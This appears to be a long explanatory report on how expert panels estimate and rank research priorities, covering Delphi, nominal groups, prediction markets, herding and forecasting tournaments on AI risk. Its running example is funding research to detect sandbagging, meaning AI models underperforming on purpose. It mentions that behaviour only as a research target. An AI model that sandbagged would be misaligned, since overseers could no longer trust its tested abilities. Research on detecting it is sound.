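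If a pilot study could show which panellist is right, the funder would switch to the sandbagging project half the time, preventing four deaths, and stay with the hospital project the other half. The average benefit would rise from the equivalent of 2.5 deaths prevented to 3.25. Achieving the same gain of 0.75 by expanding the hospital project would cost another $3 million at the same rate, so the pilot is worth buying if it costs less than that. For a funder who considers a death only as bad as $5 million of damage, the hospital project is equivalent to preventing seven deaths and is the better choice whichever panellist is right. This funder would learn just as much about sandbagging from the pilot but would still choose the hospital project.

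### Is a map of disagreement worth the trouble?

Most participants in the AI risk study spent dozens of hours on it, but the two groups converged very little. Their own forecasts suggest that events won't bring them much closer either. One of the ten-minute questions was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, including the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the AI proof of November 2026 resolves the question as "yes". According to the forecasts they gave in 2023, this puts the median sceptic's estimate of the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant's at 20%, about as far apart as when the study ended.

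One reply is that knowing where experts disagree is useful even if nobody changes their mind, and this study gives some support for that. It suggests that a funder who wants to narrow the dispute should pay for tests of dangerous abilities rather than forecasts of American economic growth, although people often argue about growth. It also shows that much of the disagreement is about timing. Some disagreements don't need to be resolved. One sceptic wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, since both were "too damn high".

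The details of the map are much less reliable. When Rosenberg and colleagues re-ran their rankings on random resamples of the participants, a few top questions kept their places, but much of the sceptics' ranking was mostly noise. Forecasts also changed with the time people spent on them. When participants were asked to imagine two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of existential catastrophe after ten minutes and 17% after about an hour, so the same event went from raising their forecast to lowering it. A funder can use such a map to decide which questions to investigate further, but should not hand out grants in order of value of information.

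Language models may also make the map easier to produce. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used them in a dispute among psychologists, reported in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026). People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when those faces also belong to a minority in the viewer's own community. The models extracted and organised each camp's claims and drafted experiments, and the researchers refined these into two preregistered studies. The error did grow, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

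Mellers and colleagues did not compare their approach with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the models may have contributed little to the agreement. Also, two experiments could answer their question, but no experiment can determine the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A model could still help with that question by sorting through hundreds of proposed cruxes and drafting precise wording for the most promising, as the Forecasting Research Institute's staff did every two weeks.

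## Which method gives more accurate answers in direct comparisons?

In experiments, Delphi and nominal groups have usually been a little more accurate than ordinary meetings, but neither has reliably beaten the other. Averaging people's separate answers achieves most of that gain. The experimenters mostly used questions whose answers they could look up, so they could measure each group's error. None of the trials described here tested structured adversarial collaboration, which aims to explain a disagreement rather than produce a single group estimate.

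### RAND's tests of its own method

*An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) concluded that anonymous feedback usually made group estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. RAND ran the experiments in 1968 with 14 groups of 11 to 30 paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The groups answered about 350 questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses.

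The stronger evidence is on feedback. When groups answered again after seeing a summary of their first answers, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, with no change in accuracy on 80. Groups that answered again without seeing a summary did not improve.

Dalkey found that people who kept their first answer tended to have been more accurate from the start. Suppose the right answer is 100. Half the group averages 120 and keeps its answers, while the other half averages 200, so the group's mean is 160. If the less accurate half changes its answers to an average of 170 after seeing the feedback, the group's mean falls to 145, although nobody has learned a new fact about the question.

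There is much less evidence against discussion. In one experiment, ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered half of 20 questions by questionnaire and half by discussion. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 of the 20 questions. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win by at least that margin about a quarter of the time. The discussions were also more disciplined than most meetings, because the groups had to list what they knew and work out each answer in several ways.

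In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, revised their answers after feedback, and then talked in groups of two or three. Feedback improved the overall median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. Discussion then improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. But discussion always came last, after feedback had corrected some of the errors.

Dalkey also cited a study by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that chose their own method were more accurate on 2. Campbell then asked the groups to meet and agree on some of the figures. The meetings worsened 7 of 9 answers from the Delphi groups but improved 6 of 9 from the other groups. Discussion may therefore help most when people haven't yet shared what they know.

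*Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) tested whether feedback improves forecasts as well as answers to almanac questions. In the study, 151 students predicted political, economic and population figures up to about six months ahead, and 32 of the 40 questions could be checked. When feedback changed the accuracy of a group's median prediction, the change was an improvement 76% of the time, compared with 60% for almanac questions. The improvement was small, though. Among groups that gave single figures, the typical median was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 afterwards.

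Facts improved accuracy much more than other people's opinions did. In an earlier series of almanac questions, some groups also received a relevant fact before answering again, and their typical error fell from a factor of 3.6 to 2.2. The comparison groups' error fell only from 3.3 to 3.1. An organiser with a small budget may therefore gain more from a good briefing than from another round of questionnaires, if relevant facts exist.

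### Nominal groups win one trial and lose another

Delphi was not the most accurate method in a trial that Gustafson and colleagues published in 1973. Participants estimated how likely it was that a person of a given height or weight was a man. Some groups used "estimate, talk, estimate", a simple form of the nominal group technique in which people answer alone, discuss the question, and answer alone again. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) report in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* that this procedure was more accurate than either Delphi or an ordinary meeting. Boje and Murnighan add that seeing other people's answers did not improve second estimates and sometimes made them worse.

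Andre Delbecq, one of Gustafson's co-authors, had helped to invent the nominal group technique, and Dalkey had helped to develop Delphi. Each method did well in a trial conducted by one of its developers. That doesn't make either result wrong, but it is a reason to look for trials by other people.

Boje and Murnighan, who invented neither method, gave 324 students two problems adapted from the 1973 trial. One asked how many of 100 people who were all 5 feet 8 inches tall would be men (the answer is 64). The students also estimated the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound. This time the nominal groups were significantly less accurate than the Delphi groups. Averaging the answers of people who worked alone was at least as accurate as either method. In both kinds of group, confidence rose from round to round but accuracy did not.

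Four questions are too few to settle which method is more accurate. Graefe and Armstrong cite the 1982 version of this study as finding no difference between Delphi and nominal groups, and they report that Fischer's 1981 trial also found none.

*Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) reports the early trial that most resembles a prediction poll, because participants gave probabilities and Seaver scored them with rules like the Brier score. Ten groups of four, mostly graduate students, worked under five conditions: no contact, Delphi, nominal group, a mix of Delphi and nominal group, and discussion until they agreed. Simple averages of answers given without contact generally scored as well as answers given after contact.

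Any contact between participants made their probabilities more extreme but less well calibrated. An average taken after a discussion may already be too extreme, so organisers who push group forecasts closer to 0% or 100% should not reuse the size of an adjustment estimated from people who worked separately.

### What the count of studies shows

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments on Delphi and counted how often it won.

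| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averages of separate answers | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary groups | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

They found no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

Delphi's record against simple averages is hard to explain by luck. If the two methods were equally accurate, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 studies, leaving out ties, less than 1% of the time. Its record against ordinary groups is weaker evidence, since it would win at least five of six studies about 11% of the time by chance. Graefe and Armstrong removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left a score of three to one. Chance alone would produce a score at least that good 31% of the time.

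Counting wins also leaves out their size, so 12 tiny improvements count the same as 12 large ones. This may be why Delphi comes out ahead of averaging in the review, while studies by Seaver and by Boje and Murnighan found little difference between the two.

Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea, partly because experimenters often failed to control how much the panellists knew or what kind of feedback they received. They argued that a Delphi study that met the ideal specification might do better. They may be right, but Delphi's wins are also harder to interpret because the studies tested a range of procedures under one name.

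### Four methods, ten percentages

Graefe and Armstrong compared ordinary meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Most groups had four to six members. Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages, and the more accurate groups (or, in the markets, the more successful traders) earned more money.

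Every question came with an earlier or related figure. For example, participants had to estimate the share of American children aged 6 to 11 who were overweight in 2004, given that it was 4% in 1974. The researchers tested whether each method differed significantly from ordinary meetings on each question.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions where it beat meetings | Questions where it did worse |
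|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.2 | | |

The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant, but with only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two.

The largest gap was on the percentage of children who are overweight, which was 18.8%. Ordinary meetings missed it by 14 points on average and Delphi groups by about 4. Delphi groups beat meetings on one other question, the share of Americans aged 65 and over. Nominal groups also beat meetings on overweight children, but did worse than meetings on the share of Americans under five. Markets did worse than meetings on the under-fives, Australia's share of the world's population, and America's share of motor vehicle production. Thirty such comparisons would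 normally produce one or two "significant" results by chance, so a difference on a single question is weak evidence.

The students in the Delphi groups had also written down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. Delphi's final answers were 3.6 points closer to the truth than these individual estimates, but only 0.5 points closer than the simple average of each group's estimates, so averaging alone accounted for about 85% of the gain. The remaining half-point was statistically significant. Nominal groups improved on the simple average by 0.4 points and markets by 0.2, but neither gain was significant.

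The markets were at a disadvantage because each had only five to seven traders, who used play money and could not explain their trades. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) had already noted in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* that markets need many participants. The geopolitical forecasting tournament was a fairer test of trading because its markets were much larger.

### People prefer the methods in a different order

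Graefe and Armstrong also asked participants to rate their group and its method. Nominal groups got the best ratings on seven of eight measures, including cooperation, satisfaction and effectiveness, and ordinary meetings usually came second. Markets came last on six measures, and traders found their method by far the hardest to take part in. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers, while people in ordinary meetings were the least confident.

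These opinions can affect how people use the results. Participants in this experiment gave their own final estimates after seeing their group's answer (Graefe 2009, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*). They departed from the market's answers more often than from those of the other methods, and doing so made the estimates less accurate. A funder might likewise override a sound forecast because it came from a process that nobody enjoyed or understood.

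### Delphi and markets on the distant future

Graefe also compared Delphi with markets outside the laboratory, in a 2007 European Union project on the future of books, games, film and other creative industries. The organisers of an online Delphi study invited 1,111 experts, and 288 started the questionnaire. It asked when 36 developments would happen, such as electronic editions making up more than 20% of book purchases. Graefe set up two prediction markets on five of these developments, with 18 experts trading in one and 20 first-year students in the other. Traders bet on whether each development would happen by 2010, between 2011 and 2020, after 2020, or never.

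The probabilities from each market had a correlation of 0.6 with those from the Delphi study, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. The design doesn't support Graefe's conclusion that markets can give reliable long-term forecasts. No outcomes were available, so Graefe valued traders' holdings at the Delphi probabilities and paid the most successful traders based on those values. This gave traders a reason to guess what the Delphi panel would say, even if they thought the panel was wrong. The result shows moderate agreement between the methods but doesn't show which was more accurate. The 2010 and 2020 deadlines have now passed, so researchers could score at least some of the forecasts against events.

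### How far do these results carry over to research priorities?

Graefe warns that findings about groups generally apply only to the kind of task studied, and uses a scheme by the psychologist Joseph McGrath to distinguish between generating ideas, finding answers and negotiating conflicts. Setting research priorities involves all three, because it requires listing areas, estimating what a grant would achieve, and weighing harms against each other. The accuracy trials cover only the estimates, and mostly estimates of facts that were already in a reference book. For example, estimating the share of Americans who were over 65 in 2000 is much easier than estimating how much $10 million would improve our chance of detecting sandbagging.

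Dalkey acknowledged that the RAND experiments dealt only with facts, and suggested indirect checks for value judgements, such as whether two very similar groups reach similar conclusions. A safety funder could do this by dividing its experts at random into two panels and asking both to rank the same areas. If the two lists differ widely, the ranking depends heavily on who was on the panel. If they match, the result is repeatable, though both panels could still share a mistake.

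Testing structured methods on students may understate how much they help experts. Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which no student was likely to have special knowledge, so the students had little to tell one another. On a safety panel, one person may know of an unpublished experiment and another may know why a similar project failed. The students also had no boss present. A junior researcher whose next grant depends on another panellist has more reason to stay quiet, so anonymity could help that researcher more than it would help a student.

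But the RAND groups improved partly because the people who kept their answers tended to be more accurate. An AI specialist may keep an answer for other reasons, such as having defended it in public for years. In that case, feedback could pull less committed panellists towards the wrong answer.

Even if the laboratory differences carried over, they would change few decisions. Suppose a grant would raise the chance of success by five percentage points more in one research area than in another, and a panel estimates both effects with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. If the panel's estimates miss by 7.2 points on average, as in the ordinary meetings, it will rank the better area first about 65% of the time. If they miss by 5.6 points, as with Delphi, it will do so about 69% of the time. This improvement is worthwhile if a second questionnaire costs little.

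Real errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A panel that overestimates every area by ten points will still rank the areas correctly, while a panel with a smaller average error may rank them wrongly if it favours one field. A trial for research funders would therefore have to score the ranking as well as the estimates.

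## Do expert panels herd, and can the procedure prevent it?

Panellists can *herd*, moving towards each other's answers for reasons other than better evidence, even when they answer anonymously. Final agreement alone doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose eleven panellists finish a Delphi study with estimates of 25% to 35% for the chance that a sandbagging test will work. They may have herded, but they may instead have learned from each other, for instance because one described a failed trial the others hadn't heard of. Or they may have shared an error from the start because they had all read the same over-optimistic paper.

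Herding can be sensible for a panellist. Someone who sees that ten colleagues answered about 30% may reasonably suspect that they know something, and moving towards 30% may improve the panellist's own estimate. But the organiser learns nothing new from the change, because the organiser already had the other ten answers.

### When people see only each other's numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people see others' answers without the reasons behind them. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's individual answers on two others, and nothing on the remaining two.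 They earned money only for getting close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to conform.

When the students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate barely improved. The truth also ended up further from the middle of the range of answers and closer to its edge. Yet the students were more confident than when they couldn't see anyone else's answers. A funder who took the narrow range as a sign of certainty would have been misled.

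Simon Farrell replied in a letter called *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011). The claim in the title follows from a rule that Lorenz and colleagues use themselves:

> average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's mean + spread of the answers

Spread here means the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. If it shrinks while the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. In this invented example, the truth is 100, and everyone moves halfway towards the group's mean after seeing it.

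| | Answers | Group mean | Squared error of the mean | Spread | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70, 90, 130, 150 | 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| After | 90, 100, 120, 130 | 110 | 100 | 250 | 350 |

Individual estimates are now much more accurate on average, but this doesn't help a funder who uses the group's mean. After two more such rounds, the answers would range from 105 to 115 and no longer include the true value. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied to Farrell by warning of "collective tunnel vision".

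The group's error fell slightly in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, mainly when students saw the average guess, but this was partly luck. Most students guessed too low, while a few wild guesses pushed the average far too high. For Switzerland's population density, for instance, the average first answer was 2,644 people per square kilometre and the true figure was 184. Students who had guessed too low got closer to the truth by moving towards the average. An organiser can't count on errors cancelling like this, and a median is less affected by wild guesses.

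Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people needed reasons as well as numbers. Students saw the estimates of their group of eight to ten, had 90 seconds to discuss each question in an online chat, and then answered again in private. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of 16 questions, while students who worked alone improved on none. But these figures also measure individual accuracy, which can improve simply because answers converge, so they are weaker evidence that discussion improved the groups' combined answers.

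### Equal networks and central figures

The accuracy of group estimates also depends on who sees whose answers. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a network without a central figure, a network with one, or a control condition. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates became more accurate in the networks without a central figure and less accurate in the networks with one, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds*.

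If panel members see only one person's answer, the group's accuracy can depend heavily on that person. In a hypothetical group of five, the true value is 100 and the first answers are 60, 80, 100, 130 and 180, with a mean of 110. If the other four see only the answer of 180 and move halfway towards it, the mean rises to 145. If the others instead see only the answer of 100 and move halfway towards that, the mean improves to 105.

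If everyone instead sees the mean and moves halfway towards it, the mean stays at 110. For an equal network to improve the group's estimate, the least accurate people have to move more than the others. RAND found this pattern in its experiments with Delphi groups, where people who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate.

Becker and colleagues concluded that influence in equal networks "reliably" improves group estimates, but a later analysis suggests that this is too strong. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-examined four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends jointly on how centralised the network is and how the first answers are distributed. The same network can therefore improve estimates on one question and worsen them on another.

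A Delphi panel resembles a network in which everyone has equal influence, because all panellists receive the same summary and nobody knows who wrote what. But if the organiser circulates only two or three comments, the panellists who wrote them gain a central position. In an IDEA discussion, a famous researcher can gain that position even if the organiser does nothing to favour them.

### Averaging several small discussions

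Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found a way to get the benefits of discussion without everyone influencing everyone else (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*). At a live event, 5,180 people individually answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

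The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's separate first answers. Answers from one or two groups were no better than the average of the same number of people answering alone. Second thoughts explain little of the gain, because answers to questions nobody had discussed improved by less than 3%.

Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. If one group settled on a high answer, another group's low answer could balance it. Navajas and colleagues found that an average of people's final answers had 26% less error when each answer came from a different group than when it included all five answers from each of a few groups.

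The groups also seem to have done more than discard wild guesses. The average of the answers they agreed on was more accurate than the average of each group's median first answer. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 as a description of how they had reached agreement, higher than any other description.

A funder with 50 experts could therefore run ten discussions of five people each and average the results. The gain may be smaller than at the live event, because AI safety specialists in separate rooms may all bring up the same papers.

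### Who changes their answer in a Delphi study?

According to the "theory of errors", Delphi works because less accurate panellists change their answers more than accurate ones do. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, found support for this in people's forecasts of economic and political events. But accuracy rose in all three versions of their procedure, including one without feedback. An improvement between rounds therefore does not prove that the feedback helped, since people may simply have thought again.

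The theory also works only if the people who hold firm are right, and on some questions people are confidently wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which participants saw only an anonymous summary of the group's answers. Social influence was substantial even on questions of pure logic, and the group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was.

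Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, explain why anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Panellists can still be swayed by the majority when a minority has the better answer, and they may treat confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. If the organiser circulates comments such as "I am certain that this cannot work", the tone may influence panellists more than the argument does.

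Bolger and Wright recommend collecting detailed reasons and making sure panellists consider them all. The evidence that reasons work better than numbers is encouraging but thin. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 trial by Best, in which a Delphi group that received reasons and statistics was more accurate than one that received only statistics. They also report that Rowe, Wright and McColl's *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005) found higher accuracy with either statistics or arguments than with no feedback. More detailed numbers may add little. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970), Dalkey, Brown and Cochran found that adding individual percentiles to the feedback gave no better accuracy than the median and quartiles alone.

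In *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts in a real study only reasons as feedback, and gave others reasons and summary statistics. Both groups changed their answers by about the same amount, but in one section of the questionnaire agreement fell among those who saw only reasons. We would expect this if experts use the statistics to see where to converge. However, more experts dropped out of the group that saw statistics, which complicates the comparison. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so we can't tell from it which group ended up closer to the truth.

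### Why fifty experts may be worth three

Even if an organiser prevents panellists from influencing each other, they can all make the same mistake. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the truth plus a random error and a constant bias. Averaging many estimates shrinks the random errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it does not reduce a bias that everyone shares.

Experts' errors usually overlap only in part. Statisticians measure the overlap by a correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If all the experts are about equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, then *n* experts are worth this many independent ones:

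> 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n)

To see why, we can split each expert's error into a part that everyone shares and a private part. The shared part accounts for a fraction *r* of the variance, and the private part for 1 − *r*. Averaging *n* answers divides the private variance by *n* but doesn't change the shared variance, so the average has a variance of r + (1 − r)/n, compared with 1 for a single expert. An average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

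| Correlation between errors | 5 experts are worth | 50 experts are worth | 500 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts is *r*, a panel of any size provides no more information than 1/*r* independent experts. At a correlation of 0.3, that limit is about 3.3 experts, and a panel of 50 is already so close to it that recruiting another 450 adds almost nothing.

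Suppose each of 50 panellists typically misjudges a project's chance of success by ten percentage points. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by 1.4 points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, it would typically be off by 5.6 points, about four times as much. A margin of error calculated as if the errors were independent would therefore be far too small.

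The 0.3 is only an illustration. Estimating the real figure requires many resolved questions, which AI safety doesn't yet have. But substantial overlap is likely in a small field. Specialists read the same papers, so a flawed experiment can mislead most of them at once. Many also depend on the same few funders, who may have hired or supported them partly because they already agreed about what matters. Anonymity lets a panellist contradict a colleague without embarrassment, but it can't undo a belief that both took from the same source.

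Close agreement in the first round doesn't reveal shared mistakes either, because people who share a mistake agree as closely as people who know the answer. Checking forecasts against outcomes can expose these mistakes. For instance, the LEAP panel's median forecasts of AI progress have so far tended to miss in the same direction. Choosing panelists with different training, employers and sources of information can make shared mistakes less likely.

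### Safeguards and the evidence for them

| Safeguard | Which methods have it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA; prediction polls and adversarial collaborations if people record forecasts before seeing others' views | Lorenz and colleagues: the truth lay nearer the middle of the answers before people saw each other's |
| Feedback of reasons | Nominal groups, IDEA and adversarial collaboration, through discussion; Delphi, through written comments; prediction polls if forecasters share their reasons | Best: more accurate than statistics alone. Meijering and Tobi: as much change, but less agreement on some items |
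| Reporting the spread | Usual in Delphi; possible in any method that keeps individual answers | Lorenz and colleagues: the spread can shrink while the group's error barely changes |
| Separate panels | Optional in every method; the IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef used eight groups | Navajas and colleagues: 26% less error when each answer came from a different group |

Private first answers are easy to collect and make the other safeguards more useful, because the organiser can go back to those answers if the panel seems to have herded. Such a panel may look more certain than is justified if the organiser has only the final spread of answers.

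Sharing panellists' reasons with the group takes more work. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* notes that organisers often don't analyse free-text answers systematically. Panellists then spend time explaining themselves for little benefit. An organiser who collects reasons should group similar ones and include arguments that only one person made. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that people are most likely to change their minds appropriately when the group is mixed and the minority's opinion is protected.

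Separate panels can also reveal disagreements between professions. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes medical trials should measure, warns that a single summary hides differences between groups and makes the result depend on each group's size. Patients, for example, are more likely than health professionals to rate an outcome as essential. A safety funder could keep laboratory staff, academics and government specialists in separate panels for the first two rounds, then show each panel the others' answers and reasons.

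An organiser can also test for herding by randomising the feedback. Half the panel receives only reasons, and the other half receives the same reasons with the median. If the second half converges much more, seeing the median is probably causing the extra convergence.

### When nobody moves

Revising an estimate too little can be as harmful as revising it too much, because a panellist who ignores good evidence wastes what the others know. Bolger and Wright report that people generally give their own opinion too much weight relative to other people's. In the 2023 study of AI risk, for instance, the two camps barely converged after weeks of debate.

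In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) tested whether people herd, using 252 participants recruited online. Each participant answered ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, then saw 6 to 18 other people's answers with reasons, selected so that two-thirds always contradicted the participant's own answer. Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve.

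Much of this stubbornness may have been justified. On eight of the ten questions, most participants answered correctly at first and then saw a majority that was wrong. In a real panel, a two-to-one majority against you would be better evidence that you were wrong. The yes-or-no format also prevented small adjustments, such as moving from 70% to 60%. Bolger and colleagues themselves note that real Delphi panels often change their answers substantially.

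Seeing three different reasons on each side, rather than one reason in several versions, made no overall difference to how often participants changed their answers. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but not to more accurate ones.

Facts may change panellists' answers more than further arguments do. Dalkey and colleagues found that giving RAND's groups relevant facts made them more accurate and led people to change more answers. The organiser of a panel on sandbagging research could therefore circulate the results of earlier detection trials before the second round. If the panellists still disagree, the organiser should report the disagreement rather than add rounds until people give in.

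## Who should be on the panel, and how many people does it need?

A panel whose members share a mistake will repeat it under any procedure, so the choice of panellists matters at least as much as the rounds and feedback. An organiser can recruit domain experts, who know the subject, or superforecasters, who have forecast accurately on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022.

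### Specialists against superforecasters

The tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related fields. Ezra Karger, one of its organisers, explained its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Across the four stages, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

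The two groups ended far apart on AI. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence when there is little risk of soon being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

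By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate on these questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

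The near-tie hides a difference on AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
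| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. So the experts' greater accuracy on AI may come partly from a general tendency to expect fast progress, which happened to be right for AI.

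Another set of forecasts supports giving AI specialists a place on the panel. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

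Combining people's forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. In the XPT, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. An organiser can still show the panel the trend line and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

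Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so we can't use it to judge whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction risk. For long-run questions, the tournament also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. The fifth of AI experts who did best on this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, far below the 3% for all AI experts. But that group was only five people, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. An organiser who gave extra weight to people with high reciprocal scores might just be favouring those who know the other panellists' opinions.

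The disagreement on risk may matter less to a funder than it seems. The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a $50 billion budget starting from nothing. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, before and after the tournament, except that superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion at the end. They may have thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was currently underfunded.

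### Who can predict the result of an experiment?

A research funder has to predict whether projects will work, which is a different skill from forecasting test scores. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) studied a closer case by asking forecasters to predict the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Their instructions differed in one paragraph, which offered, for example, a small bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. Forecasters saw the average scores for three levels of pay, then predicted the average for each of 15 other versions.

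The forecasters included 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, as well as doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and 762 online workers. Academics predicted the size of the scores better than undergraduates, business students and online workers did, but were no better at ranking the 15 versions. In most groups, an individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the correlation was 0.83 for academics and 0.95 for online workers.

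Many online workers had guessed too low for every version, which spoils their estimates but leaves their ranking of the versions intact. A funder choosing between research areas needs the ranking more than the exact figures, so this seems to favour a large panel of lay people. But few people can imagine how a sandbagging test would work on a new model, while anyone can imagine whether a bonus would make them press keys faster. DellaVigna and Pope also point out that their forecasters took only a few minutes, and that experts might do better with more time or on questions that need institutional knowledge.

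Among the academics, full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and highly cited people did no better than those with few citations. Having published on the topic of a particular version didn't help either. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate, so an organiser who fills a panel by reputation is probably making a common mistake.

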